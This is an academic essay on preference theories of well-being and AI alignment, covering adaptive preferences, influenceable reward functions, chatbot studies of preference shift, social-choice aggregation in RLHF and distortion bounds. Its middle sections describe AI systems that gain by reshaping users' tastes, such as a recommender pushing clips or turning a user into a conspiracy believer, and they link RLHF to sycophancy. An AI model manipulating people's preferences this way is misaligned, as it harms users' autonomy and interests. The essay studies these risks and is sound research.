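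This person also might not want what is good for Jayamma. Sobel suggested that someone who had known every kind of life might see her actual life the way most people see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person changed this much may have no special authority over the one she used to be. Railton's version helps a little, because the adviser considers what she would want if she were back in Jayamma's place. But the adviser also has to care about Jayamma, and knowing more doesn't ensure that she will.

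A theorist could also require the informed Jayamma to be free from fear and have a proper sense of her own worth. She would then surely want equal pay. But the second requirement assumes she is worth as much as the men at the kiln, and the theorist hasn't derived this from anything she prefers. Letting her choose the requirements is no safer, because a woman who has learned to defer to her husband might choose to want whatever he thinks best. Brandt could say that facts and logic are neutral between people's values, and that almost everyone accepts correction by them. That is an advantage in cases like Lonnie's, but such correction can't help when a person's low expectations don't depend on any error.

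### Whether the women really preferred it

H. E. Baber, a philosopher who defends preference theories, thinks the critics have misdescribed the women, because people in such conditions usually don't prefer them to better ones. Suppose Vasanti rated a safe home of her own at 10, life with her husband at 3 and destitution at 0. While she couldn't get the safe home, she chose life with her husband. Under a preference theory, she can still count as badly off because she lacked what she ranked highest. Her later life supports this. She eventually left her husband and went back to her family, and a loan from a women's organisation helped her become independent.

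This is a good defence of preferences as rankings, but it doesn't help a machine that learns them from choices. Such a machine would see Vasanti choose the 3 over the 0 and never learn about the 10. It would have to ask her about lives she couldn't have, and she might not think of them.

Jayamma too might have accepted equal pay if anyone had offered it. Her silence shows that she thought protest was useless, not that she wanted less. A harder case is a woman who would refuse equal pay because she believes men deserve more. Baber argues that people who really have learned to like conditions that others think bad are typically better off when they get them. That is often true. Someone who has come to love a quiet village gains nothing when an official moves her to the city. The woman who refuses equal pay probably also wants medicine and schooling that the money would pay for, so a preferentist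 can say that her refusal frustrates her other preferences. But if she has stopped wanting those things too, a preferentist must say that she is doing well, and few people will believe it.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. He separates good ones from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If a runner injures her knee, takes up swimming and endorses her new preference, it is worth acting on, even though the injury caused it. Bruckner is right that a preference can be good despite an unhappy origin. His test is weaker when the same upbringing shaped both the preference and the reflection, as it may have for a woman who thinks men deserve more than women.

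Other critics find the whole diagnosis disrespectful. Uma Narayan wrote in 2002 about women in Old Delhi who veil and live in partial seclusion. The women could describe the drawbacks in detail, as well as the standing and security they gained, so she thought it wrong to treat them as dupes. An assistant that treated poor women's requests as symptoms of oppression, but bankers' requests as free choices, would insult the women and often be mistaken.

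The charge is justified against anyone who would override them, for much the same reasons Harsanyi gave for letting people live by their own wants. But it doesn't show that Jayamma's wage is fair. Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so a woman could receive equal pay and give it all to her brother. Making sure Vasanti has somewhere else to go doesn't override her either.

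### A documentary or a clip

Nobody had to plan Jayamma's resignation. An AI system that aims to satisfy people, however, can gain by changing what they want. Suppose a recommender system serves a user who values a documentary at 2 and a short clip at 1. If it shows her clips, her tastes change, and she then values a documentary at 1 and a clip at 3. Over ten days, the two plans score as follows:

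| Plan | By her first taste | By the taste that clips produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ten documentaries | 20 | 10 |
| Ten clips | 10 | 30 |

The system should show documentaries according to her first taste and clips according to her second. We can't choose between them by noting that 30 is more than 20, because the two tastes have no common scale, just as the two patients who needed the same treatment had none.

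Her preferences don't determine which taste should count. She will probably choose the first if the system asks before it starts, but she may well choose the second if it asks afterwards. The table also doesn't show whether the change is for the worse, since the same numbers could describe someone who preferred pop songs until a friend taught her to love opera.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such cases. Russell is one of the co-authors. At each step, the model records the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. The AI system's actions can change both. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R with the subscript θ, so the score of a ten-day plan is:

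R_θ(day 1) + R_θ(day 2) + … + R_θ(day 10)

Someone still has to decide which θ goes into each term. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The user's case is ambiguous, and more data about her wouldn't help, because in the model the designers already know all her possible tastes.

### Eight ways to score a changed taste

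Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different way of scoring changing tastes. The table applies them to the user, on the assumption that her taste changes permanently after one clip and that without the system she would keep watching documentaries.

| Notion | How it scores a plan | Choice here | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day by that day's taste | Clips, 28 to 20 | Rewards a system for making people easier to please |
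| Final reward | Every day by her taste at the end | Clips, 30 to 20 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Every day by her taste at the start | Documentaries, 20 to 10 | Can hold her to a taste she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had without the system | Documentaries, 20 to 10 | Gives up on helping her to improve on those tastes, and can still push her away from them |
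| Constrained real-time reward | By each day's taste, but the system may not alter how her tastes develop | Documentaries | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | By today's taste, ignoring all later days | Documentaries, 2 to 1 | Limits what the system can do, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designers treat as correct | Depends on the taste they pick | Needs a value judgement to pick it |
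| ParetoUD | By every taste she could have, none of which may rate the plan below having no system | Documentaries | Often allows only doing nothing |

The real-time score for clips is 28 because she watches the first one with her old taste and the other nine with her new one: 1 + 9 × 3 = 28. Over two days the plans tie at 4, and from the third day clips score higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible tastes where the change can't be reversed. If the new taste can bring a higher long-run average reward than the best the system can achieve without changing the old one, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change it.

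In their own example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. A real-time system scores each exposure by his taste at the time, so the first scores −100 and each later one scores 100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it will therefore turn him into a believer.

Carroll and colleagues use a case adapted from Parfit to argue that scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there as he grows unhappier. It changes what he wants, even though it ignores that change when it scores the result. Short-sighted systems fail differently, because they ignore later effects. For example, a misleading headline may earn the most today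 but lose the user's trust tomorrow.

Carroll and colleagues' rule, ParetoUD, considers only plans that are at least as good as having no system, judged by every taste the user could have. From these, it picks a plan to which no alternative is better by one taste without being worse by another. This protects the user from clips, because they score 10 by her first taste, and she would have had 20 without the system. But the protection depends on what she would have done alone. If she would have watched nothing, both plans are better than that by both tastes, and the rule can't choose between them. In Bob's case, the rule doesn't allow the system to act at all.

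The informed-preference theories come closest to privileged reward, since they use one improved set of preferences to evaluate everything. The difficulty, as the recommender example shows, is that the user may have to acquire a taste for clips to know what loving them is like, and the informed user would then prefer clips.

A preferentist can suggest asking the user beforehand whether she wants to become someone who loves clips. This is a sensible safeguard, and it explains why nobody objects to opera lessons that a person signs up for. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model cannot directly express preferences about such changes. But if the user is later glad that she changed, that is also a preference about the change. Giving her earlier answer priority is a rule about consent, and the preferentist has to defend it separately.

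These deliberately simple examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also draw rough comparisons with existing methods. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time row. RLHF resembles the final row because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, which may help explain sycophancy. The RLHF comparison is loose, since reading two answers about rice hardly changes a rater.

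### Whether AI systems change what people want

Several recent experiments tested whether weeks of use change people's preferences about AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how much it acted like a friend by joking, displaying feeling and showing interest in the user. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

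But people who had used the friendlier versions were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, and were sadder when conversations ended. The friendlier versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. "Preference" can mean, among other things, a disposition to choose or a liking, and for these participants the two moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues warn that the single-conversation ratings developers commonly use for training overestimate how much people will like the friendlier behaviour later.

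In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

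In a 28-day study with OpenAI, the share of 981 participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (They could pick both.) The topic made a large difference:

| Daily conversations about | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal subjects | 31.6% | 43.2% |
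| Anything the user liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal subjects | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the differences between the groups are good evidence that personal conversations caused part of the shift. But the analysis covers fewer than half of the more than 2,500 people who enrolled, and Shi and colleagues recorded what people said they would choose but didn't track whom they actually turned to.

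Some of the change may also come from learning. After the five-minute chats, people who had wanted to talk to a human rated the AI's support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had expected to rate it. Like the patient who read about a new trial, they found out how well something worked and changed an instrumental preference. On an informed-preference theory, that change could be an improvement.

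A three-week trial comes closer to the documentary example, in which the old option loses value. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and gave a control group no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Their preference for asking close friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot was also about a third of a point smaller, though they didn't spend measurably less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who are easily understood by a machine come to expect more of their friends. Their statistical analysis fits that explanation but can't establish it, and the effects are small.

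*Tailored to you* (2026) likewise reports that people felt closer to a model and disclosed more to it over repeated sessions, but doesn't claim that one caused the other.

Other preferences seem steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. By 2025 the share who used AI daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed too easily, because the researchers showed them their own words. Even so, heavy use does not change everything people want.

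The three controlled trials show that AI systems can shift preferences, mostly by modest amounts. Because researchers decided how the chatbots would behave, the trials are not evidence that a system has learned to make people easier to satisfy, which is the danger Carroll and colleagues describe.

### Limits on how a system may change people

If AI systems will change people anyway, designers could try to govern the direction and speed of the change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

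- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should not seriously regret the course it took.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase the factual errors that feed her preferences.
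- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, or her wants conflict or keep shifting, it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence is the easiest to quantify. Each day, the system measures the distance between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have had under some baseline, then adds up these distances. The total must stay within a budget B, and no single day's distance may exceed a fixed maximum. In the documentary example, the tastes (2, 1) and (1, 3) differ by 1 + 2 = 3. If her taste changes after the first day, the total over ten days is 9 × 3 = 27, so a budget of 10 would rule out the clips.

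It would also rule out the opera lessons, which have the same numbers. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should vary with the context, and an educational system might have to match a human tutor rather than do nothing. That is reasonable, but designers must decide which changes count as education before they can choose a baseline.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward row, because at the end of ten days the user who loves clips will look back and approve. Requiring epistemic integrity doesn't rule out the clips either, since she can love them without believing anything false. Requiring inner coherence might rule them out if she still thinks of herself as a serious person and feels torn, but the system could also end that conflict by getting her to drop the ambition.

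Kanwal and Tran present the limits as normative choices that others may revise, and they leave the thresholds open. They define well-being to include objective parts of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, so their proposal is not purely preferentist.

Jayamma's case shows why they need more than preferences. An assistant could help her budget on her wage and never mention that the men earn more. Her modest wants would cause no inner conflict, she would look back without regret, and the assistant would have neither changed her preferences nor given her a false belief. Her wants are also settled and easy to learn, so the assistant would have no special duty to widen her options. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects discrimination. Under that baseline, telling Jayamma about a kiln with equal pay, and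 so leading her to want more, would use up the assistant's influence budget just as a stream of clips would.

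## A monument or a meal, and fair trade-offs between people

Jayamma's low expectations would put her at a disadvantage again if a government gave each person only enough money to satisfy them, because so little would satisfy her. To divide money, a government has to compare how a policy affects different people. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, called a standard for such comparisons subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He thought subjective standards conflict with ordinary moral beliefs about how urgent people's claims are. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

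The man wants the monument more than he wants to eat well. But Scanlon argued that he has a weaker claim to other people's help with the monument than with getting enough to eat. A neighbour with food to spare would find it harder to refuse him rice than marble for the monument.

The man ranks the marble and the rice himself, so the example doesn't require anyone to compare one person's preferences with another's. If the strength of a claim depended on the strength of the preference behind it, neighbours who could afford only one gift should buy him the marble. Those who would buy the rice must be judging his claim by something else, such as how badly people in general need food. His wish may still count for something, and the neighbours have no right to stop him from swapping the rice for marble. Thomas Nagel drew a similar contrast in 1986. If Nagel has a bad headache, anyone has a reason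 to want it to stop, but if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have very little reason to care whether he succeeds.

A preferentist might answer that a hungry man can't do most of the other things he wants to do, so food satisfies more of his preferences than it seems to. That is usually true, but this man has taken it into account and still wants the monument more. A better answer is that a monument to a god isn't for the man's own benefit. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (1989) measures welfare by preferences, but counts only what a person prefers "insofar as she seeks her own advantage". By that measure food might come first. But the man may believe that the monument will save his soul, in which case wanting it is as self-interested as wanting food. Arneson also uses informed preferences, so the neighbours might have to find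 out whether the god exists before deciding what to give.

It can also seem disrespectful to overrule the man. If the monument matters more to him than food, someone who cares about him should presumably care more about the monument too. A close friend might spend her weekends carrying stone for it. But strangers with limited money have to decide what they owe each of many people, and can't adopt everyone's projects as a friend might.

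Scanlon was less confident about how to justify an objective standard, writing that the reasons for using one seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". For example, someone might argue that the claim to food is stronger because food is more urgent, and that food is more urgent because people have a strong claim to it. One way to avoid this is to find a list of needs that people with very different aims could all accept when they make claims on one another. The believer and an atheist could agree about food but not about monuments. But a man who thinks his soul is at stake may see no reason to accept a list that leaves out the monument.

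People use rough objective measures anyway. In *Well-Being from One Economist's Perspective*, a reply to a lecture by Scanlon, the economist Peter Hammond mentions a piece of software that cost $25 or the price of 20 loaves of bread in the buyer's country, whichever was less. The seller didn't try to find out how much anyone wanted the program.

### Expensive tastes

Equality of welfare, by the definition Arneson quotes in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, requires a society to transfer resources until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin argued against this idea by pointing to people with expensive tastes, who need more money than others to be equally satisfied.

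Suppose Rosa and Clare have £400 a month to share, and each gets one unit of satisfaction from every £10 she spends on beer. With £200 each, they both get 20 units. Clare then trains herself to enjoy only champagne, which costs her £30 a unit. To be equally satisfied again, at 10 units each, Clare would need £300 and Rosa £100, so Rosa would lose half her money because Clare changed her own tastes.

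Maximising total satisfaction has the opposite result. Rosa would get all £400, because it would give her 40 units of satisfaction, and Clare would get nothing. Both methods use the same facts about what the two women prefer, and neither result looks fair.

Jayamma is Clare's opposite, so a policy of equal satisfaction could take money from her and give it to Clare. Arneson quotes a similar point from John Rawls, who wrote that people with less expensive tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and that it is considered unfair to give them less so that others can avoid the results of their own lack of foresight.

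Arneson accepts the objection to equal welfare but keeps preferences as the measure. He proposes giving people equal opportunity for welfare. Roughly, each person should start adult life with options that offer her the same prospects of satisfaction as everyone else, if she chooses sensibly. Clare had the same prospects as Rosa and chose to cultivate her taste, so Rosa owes her nothing. Likewise, no one owes compensation to a gambler who began with a fair share and lost it, or to a woman who is less satisfied than she might have been because she devoted herself to saving whales.

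This theory still gives extra help to people whose preferences are expensive through no choice of their own. Arneson imagines two poor tribes that a government subsidises, which differ only in that one uses peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, he says, the first tribe could fairly ask for a larger subsidy, even though its members identify with their religion and would not want to give it up.

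If the man with the monument grew up in a faith that requires monuments and the price of marble rose, he could make the same argument, and Arneson's theory would seem to support helping him pay. Scanlon had already argued in 1986 that it would be absurd to compensate people for having a religious upbringing that makes them harder to satisfy. Arneson grants that such a policy might be wrong overall, partly because it would hurt innocent parents, but he denies that this makes the inequality fair. The tribes may seem to have a strong claim mainly because they are poor. Few people would want to subsidise expensive incense for a community of bankers, even if the bankers had never chosen their religion.

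Arneson's best argument is that an objective standard has trouble explaining which opportunities matter. He discusses Amartya Sen's proposal, which Nussbaum shares, to judge people's lives by their capabilities. Most people can't trek to the South Pole, eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, or scratch a neighbour's dog at the exact moment when it itches most. It doesn't matter that they can't, and the obvious explanation is that they don't want to. Anyone who says that an unwanted capability is valuable has to explain its value in some other way.

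But Arneson concedes in a note that a preference theory of equality would seem to need "a normative account of healthy preference formation that is not itself preference-based". Without one, Jayamma's acceptance of low pay would count the same as a wish she had formed in better conditions. His theory also relies on the principle that people should bear the consequences of their own choices. That principle is reasonable, but it isn't among Rosa's and Clare's preferences.

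### What Harsanyi's theorem establishes

An aid agency that wanted to rely on preferences might turn to Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem assumes that the overall ranking and each person's ranking obey expected utility theory. It also assumes a Pareto principle, which Hilary Greaves states in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. If everyone ranks A at least as high as B, then A is at least as good as B overall, and if someone also ranks A strictly higher, A is strictly better overall. Harsanyi usually read the rankings as preferences, whereas Greaves reads them as rankings of how good the options are for each person.

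A small example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose Ben is the man who wants a monument and Ana is a neighbour who needs a meal. (They are not the two raters who judged the answers about rice.) Ana's utility is 1 if she gets the meal and 0 otherwise, and Ben's is 1 if he gets the monument and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the overall value of giving nobody anything is 0, that of giving Ana the meal is a, and that of giving Ben the monument is b. By the Pareto principle, a and b are positive.

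Now suppose the agency can also offer a compromise that each of them values at 0.5. Ana is indifferent between the compromise and a coin toss that decides between the meal and the monument, since the toss gives her a 50 per cent chance of 1. So is Ben. By the Pareto principle, the compromise must be exactly as good as the toss. By expected utility theory, the toss is worth half of a plus half of b. Hence:

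value of the compromise = a × 0.5 + b × 0.5

The same reasoning applies to any other pair of utilities. It doesn't tell the agency what a and b are.

The assumptions are also more controversial than they look. If the meal and the monument are equally good, then the coin toss is worth as much as giving the money to Ben. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss seems fairer, because it gives both people a chance. Someone who cares about equality may also reject the Pareto principle when it covers gambles. Suppose Ana and Ben can each have 0.49 for certain, or can toss a coin that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. Both prefer the toss, since it gives each of them 0.5 on average, so the principle requires it even though one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

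Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont raised a different problem about risk. They argued that people may be the best judges of what they like, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. For example, two people might both favour a bet only because each mistakenly expects to win. An agency that knew the odds would have little reason to give weight to their agreement.

### Ana's meal and Ben's monument

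Suppose the agency accepts the theorem anyway and can pay for only one of the two gifts. If it adds the utilities as they stand, the gifts tie, because Ana and Ben would each gain 1. But Ben's scale is as arbitrary as the scales of the two patients who wanted the same treatment, so the agency could just as well multiply all his numbers by 3.

| Scales used | Gain from the meal | Gain from the monument | Result |
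|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Ben's multiplied by 3 | 1 | 3 | Monument |
| Ana's multiplied by 3 | 3 | 1 | Meal |

Ben's preferences are the same in both rows. A 50% chance of the monument is worth 0.5 to him on the original scale and 1.5 on the enlarged one. Both values are halfway between nothing and the monument, so he would accept and refuse the same gambles. Even if the agency knew every choice both people would make for themselves, it still wouldn't know which row to use. It could cancel the enlargement by giving Ben a weight of one third, but then it would have to justify that weight.

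People compare others' feelings all the time. A parent with two crying children can often judge which one is more upset, and she is probably right, but she uses their faces, their voices and her knowledge of children, not only their rankings. A machine might one day make such comparisons better than parents can, but Scanlon's objection would remain. Even if a perfect measure of desire showed that Ben wants his monument three times as much as Ana wants her meal, many people would still feed Ana. Harsanyi excluded cruel wishes from the sum, but wanting to honour a god isn't cruel, so Ben's wish would still count.

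### Finding a common scale

One method uses Harsanyi's impartial observer, who picks the gift she would prefer if she had an equal chance of being Ana or Ben. Philosophers call such preferences "extended" because they rank lives as different people live them.

To choose, the observer has to compare being Ana with a meal to being Ben with a monument, taking on each person's body and wants. An observer who shares Ben's faith might dread being Ben without the monument, while one who doesn't might dread Ana's hunger much more. If they disagree, the agency has to decide whose extended preferences to use. A defender can reply that two observers who fully understood both lives would agree, but the observers might understand perfectly how each life feels and still disagree about which is worse.

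The method also includes moral assumptions. The equal chances reflect the view that Ana and Ben matter equally, which is attractive, but neither of them has to prefer it. The result also depends on the observer's attitude to risk. Suppose the two people do have a common scale, and one policy gives each of them 0.4 while another gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Harsanyi's observer would choose the second policy because its average is higher, at 0.5. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they should make the worst position as good as possible, so they would choose the first.

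Another method sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. It is fair in the way a ballot is, because nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly than others. If the only options are nothing, the meal and the monument, the meal and the monument tie. But suppose somebody adds a temple to the list, and Ben wants it four times as much as the monument. The temple now scores 1 for him and the monument only 0.25, so by this method the agency should feed Ana. Adding the temple changes who gets help even though the agency can't afford to build it.

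The agency could avoid this by scaling each person's preferences from 0, for the worst life she could possibly have, to 1, for the best. But nobody can list all those lives, and the method assumes that the distance between the worst and the best matters equally for everyone. With a shorter list, the method makes trivial wishes look serious. A comfortable man choosing between two colours for a park bench would have the same range as a woman choosing between dinner and no dinner.

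The agency might instead compare whole lives. If Ana has gone hungry for years and Ben has had a long and mostly happy life, the meal seems to matter more. This is close to how people think, and it takes in history that current preferences leave out. But the agency needs a measure. If it uses health and nutrition, it has adopted an objective standard. If it adds up how far each person has got what they wanted, it still needs a common scale, and it will conclude that Jayamma has done well.

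Hammond accepts that such comparisons involve moral judgement. In his version of utilitarianism, a person's utility represents which decisions would be right if they affected only that person. He calls these utilities measures of "individual ethical value" and maximises their sum. This solves the problem by putting the moral judgement into the numbers before adding them up. He acknowledges that these values may conflict with what people prefer, and says that what they should include is still an open question. Greaves also notes that some versions of Harsanyi's theorem reach equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, which roughly means that it makes no difference who is who. This axiom is a principle of equal treatment that hardly anyone would reject, though Ben might prefer an exception for believers.

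### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Sen raised a separate objection, which would remain even if everyone had the same preferences and counted equally. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles. Nobody has shown that equal gains in well-being correspond to equal gains in these utilities. Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), and it is now named after both of them. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome calls it "the standard objection".

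Suppose Ben has a brother who shares his faith, and the agency has enough marble for one large monument or two small ones. Each brother cares only about his own monument. On a scale where a large monument has a utility of 1 and none has a utility of 0, a small one has a utility of 0.6, because each brother finds it exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a large one and otherwise nothing. But that choice may partly reflect a dislike of risk. A small monument might do each brother only 0.36 as much good as a large one, and he might accept it because he dreads ending up with none.

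| | Sum of utilities from gambles | Sum of well-being, on Sen's reading |
|---|---|---|
| One large monument | 1 | 1 |
| Two small monuments | 1.2 | 0.72 |

If the agency accepts Harsanyi's assumptions and gives the brothers equal weight, it should build two small monuments. Sen argues that it may not be acting as a utilitarian when it does this. On his reading, it gives up some total well-being to spread the rest more evenly, as someone who gives priority to the worse off would.

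Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to follow utilitarian policies while disguising the fact. If we choose policies by adding up these utilities, he saw nothing to gain from refusing to call them welfare, and described the refusal as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that this misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one exact quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but it wasn't settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi was proposing a precise meaning for a vague word and investigating what followed from it, not confusing two quantities.

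Her defence is convincing about the word, and it leaves Harsanyi's recommendation about the marble intact. It offers less comfort to anyone who hoped the theorem would prove utilitarians right, since utilitarians too would have had to choose a meaning for "well-being". The technical debate has continued. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) admitted that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he didn't think it settled the matter. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions under which the theorem's conclusion can have a utilitarian meaning. None of this helps to choose between Ana and Ben, because Greaves herself accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, and she sets the weights aside.

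### Pooled ratings as votes

Companies that train chatbots on many people's ratings have to combine those people's preferences too, and the training method does this automatically. The reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and randomly picked pairs of answers, these scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule.

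Under this rule, each option gets a point whenever a voter prefers it to another option, and the option with the most points wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Points against red | Points against green | Points against blue | Total |
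|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five voters put blue first. The paper describes this as counterintuitive. There is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last, but it wins only because green is on the ballot. If the voters had compared only red and blue, blue would have won three to two. Green affects the result just as the temple affected Ana and Ben, so a developer could change which answer a chatbot learns to give by including a third answer that nobody likes best.

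The Borda count also only weakly reflects how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Its developer asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80 of 100 users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1, while the other 20 need the grant to afford college and gain 30 from hearing about it. The vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant. The average utility of mentioning it is (20 × 30 − 80 × 1)/100 = 5.2, so a developer who maximised the average would mention it.

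Here the average gives the better answer, because the users with the strongest preferences also have the most urgent need. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases. If 20 of the users were like Ben and wanted the chatbot to recommend giving all charity money to monuments, the same numbers would make the average favour them too.

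*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that training on pooled ratings will dilute what a large group strongly wants, smooth away rare but important preferences, and reward raters who misreport their views once they understand the rule. In the colour example, one of the three voters who favour blue could misreport by ranking red last. Red would then drop to 6 points, tying with blue, and green would rise to 3.

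Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Scoring an answer by its harshest judges resembles Rawls's rule of making the worst position as good as possible. This is a sensible way to avoid harmful answers, but it would have kept the chatbot from mentioning the Pell Grant if the people bored by it were the harshest judges.

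### How far training can miss the average

RLHF can fail to satisfy raters even on average, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how badly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a chatbot could have achieved to the average it achieves after training. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 4 would mean that raters could end up with a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

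They assume that each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, so a larger β means that people pick their preferred answer more reliably. A little unreliability is useful because people waver more when their preference is weaker, so enough ratings give some evidence of how strong the preference is. As β rises, even people with weak preferences choose consistently, and that evidence disappears.

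Suppose β is 5. Of 100 raters, 20 get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 80 get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The 20 choose A more than 99 per cent of the time. The 80 care so little that they choose B only about 62 per cent of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of all comparisons, so the two answers look equally good. But A's average utility is 0.2, while B's is 0.08. If there were many other answers like B, every pair would look tied, and a developer who had one comparison from each rater could find A only by luck.

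Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per rater, and enough possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For a β of 5 this is about 2.5, so raters could get only about 40 per cent of the best possible average, however many of them took part. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, achieves this limit. RLHF does worse. If nothing restricts how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and it never exceeds the square of the limit, or about 6.4 for a β of 5.

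Developers normally restrict how far training moves the chatbot, and with this restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In the example from Gölz and colleagues, raters mostly compare answers A and B with a popular third answer, C, which the chatbot almost never wrote before training. The reward model fits the many comparisons with C but fits the few between A and B poorly, and it scores B above A even though A has a much higher average utility. The restriction stops the chatbot from switching to C, so training moves it toward B. If the developer also pairs up the answers unevenly, the distortion can have no upper limit, even when β stays fixed.

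These are worst cases, and they don't show that any chatbot in use has left its raters so badly off. The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the answers people rate and the answers the chatbot tends to write. A developer can reduce this mismatch by collecting ratings on the chatbot's own answers, but Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons identify the average ranking when, roughly, raters' views vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That condition might hold for the tone of a recipe, but it clearly fails for the Pell Grant.

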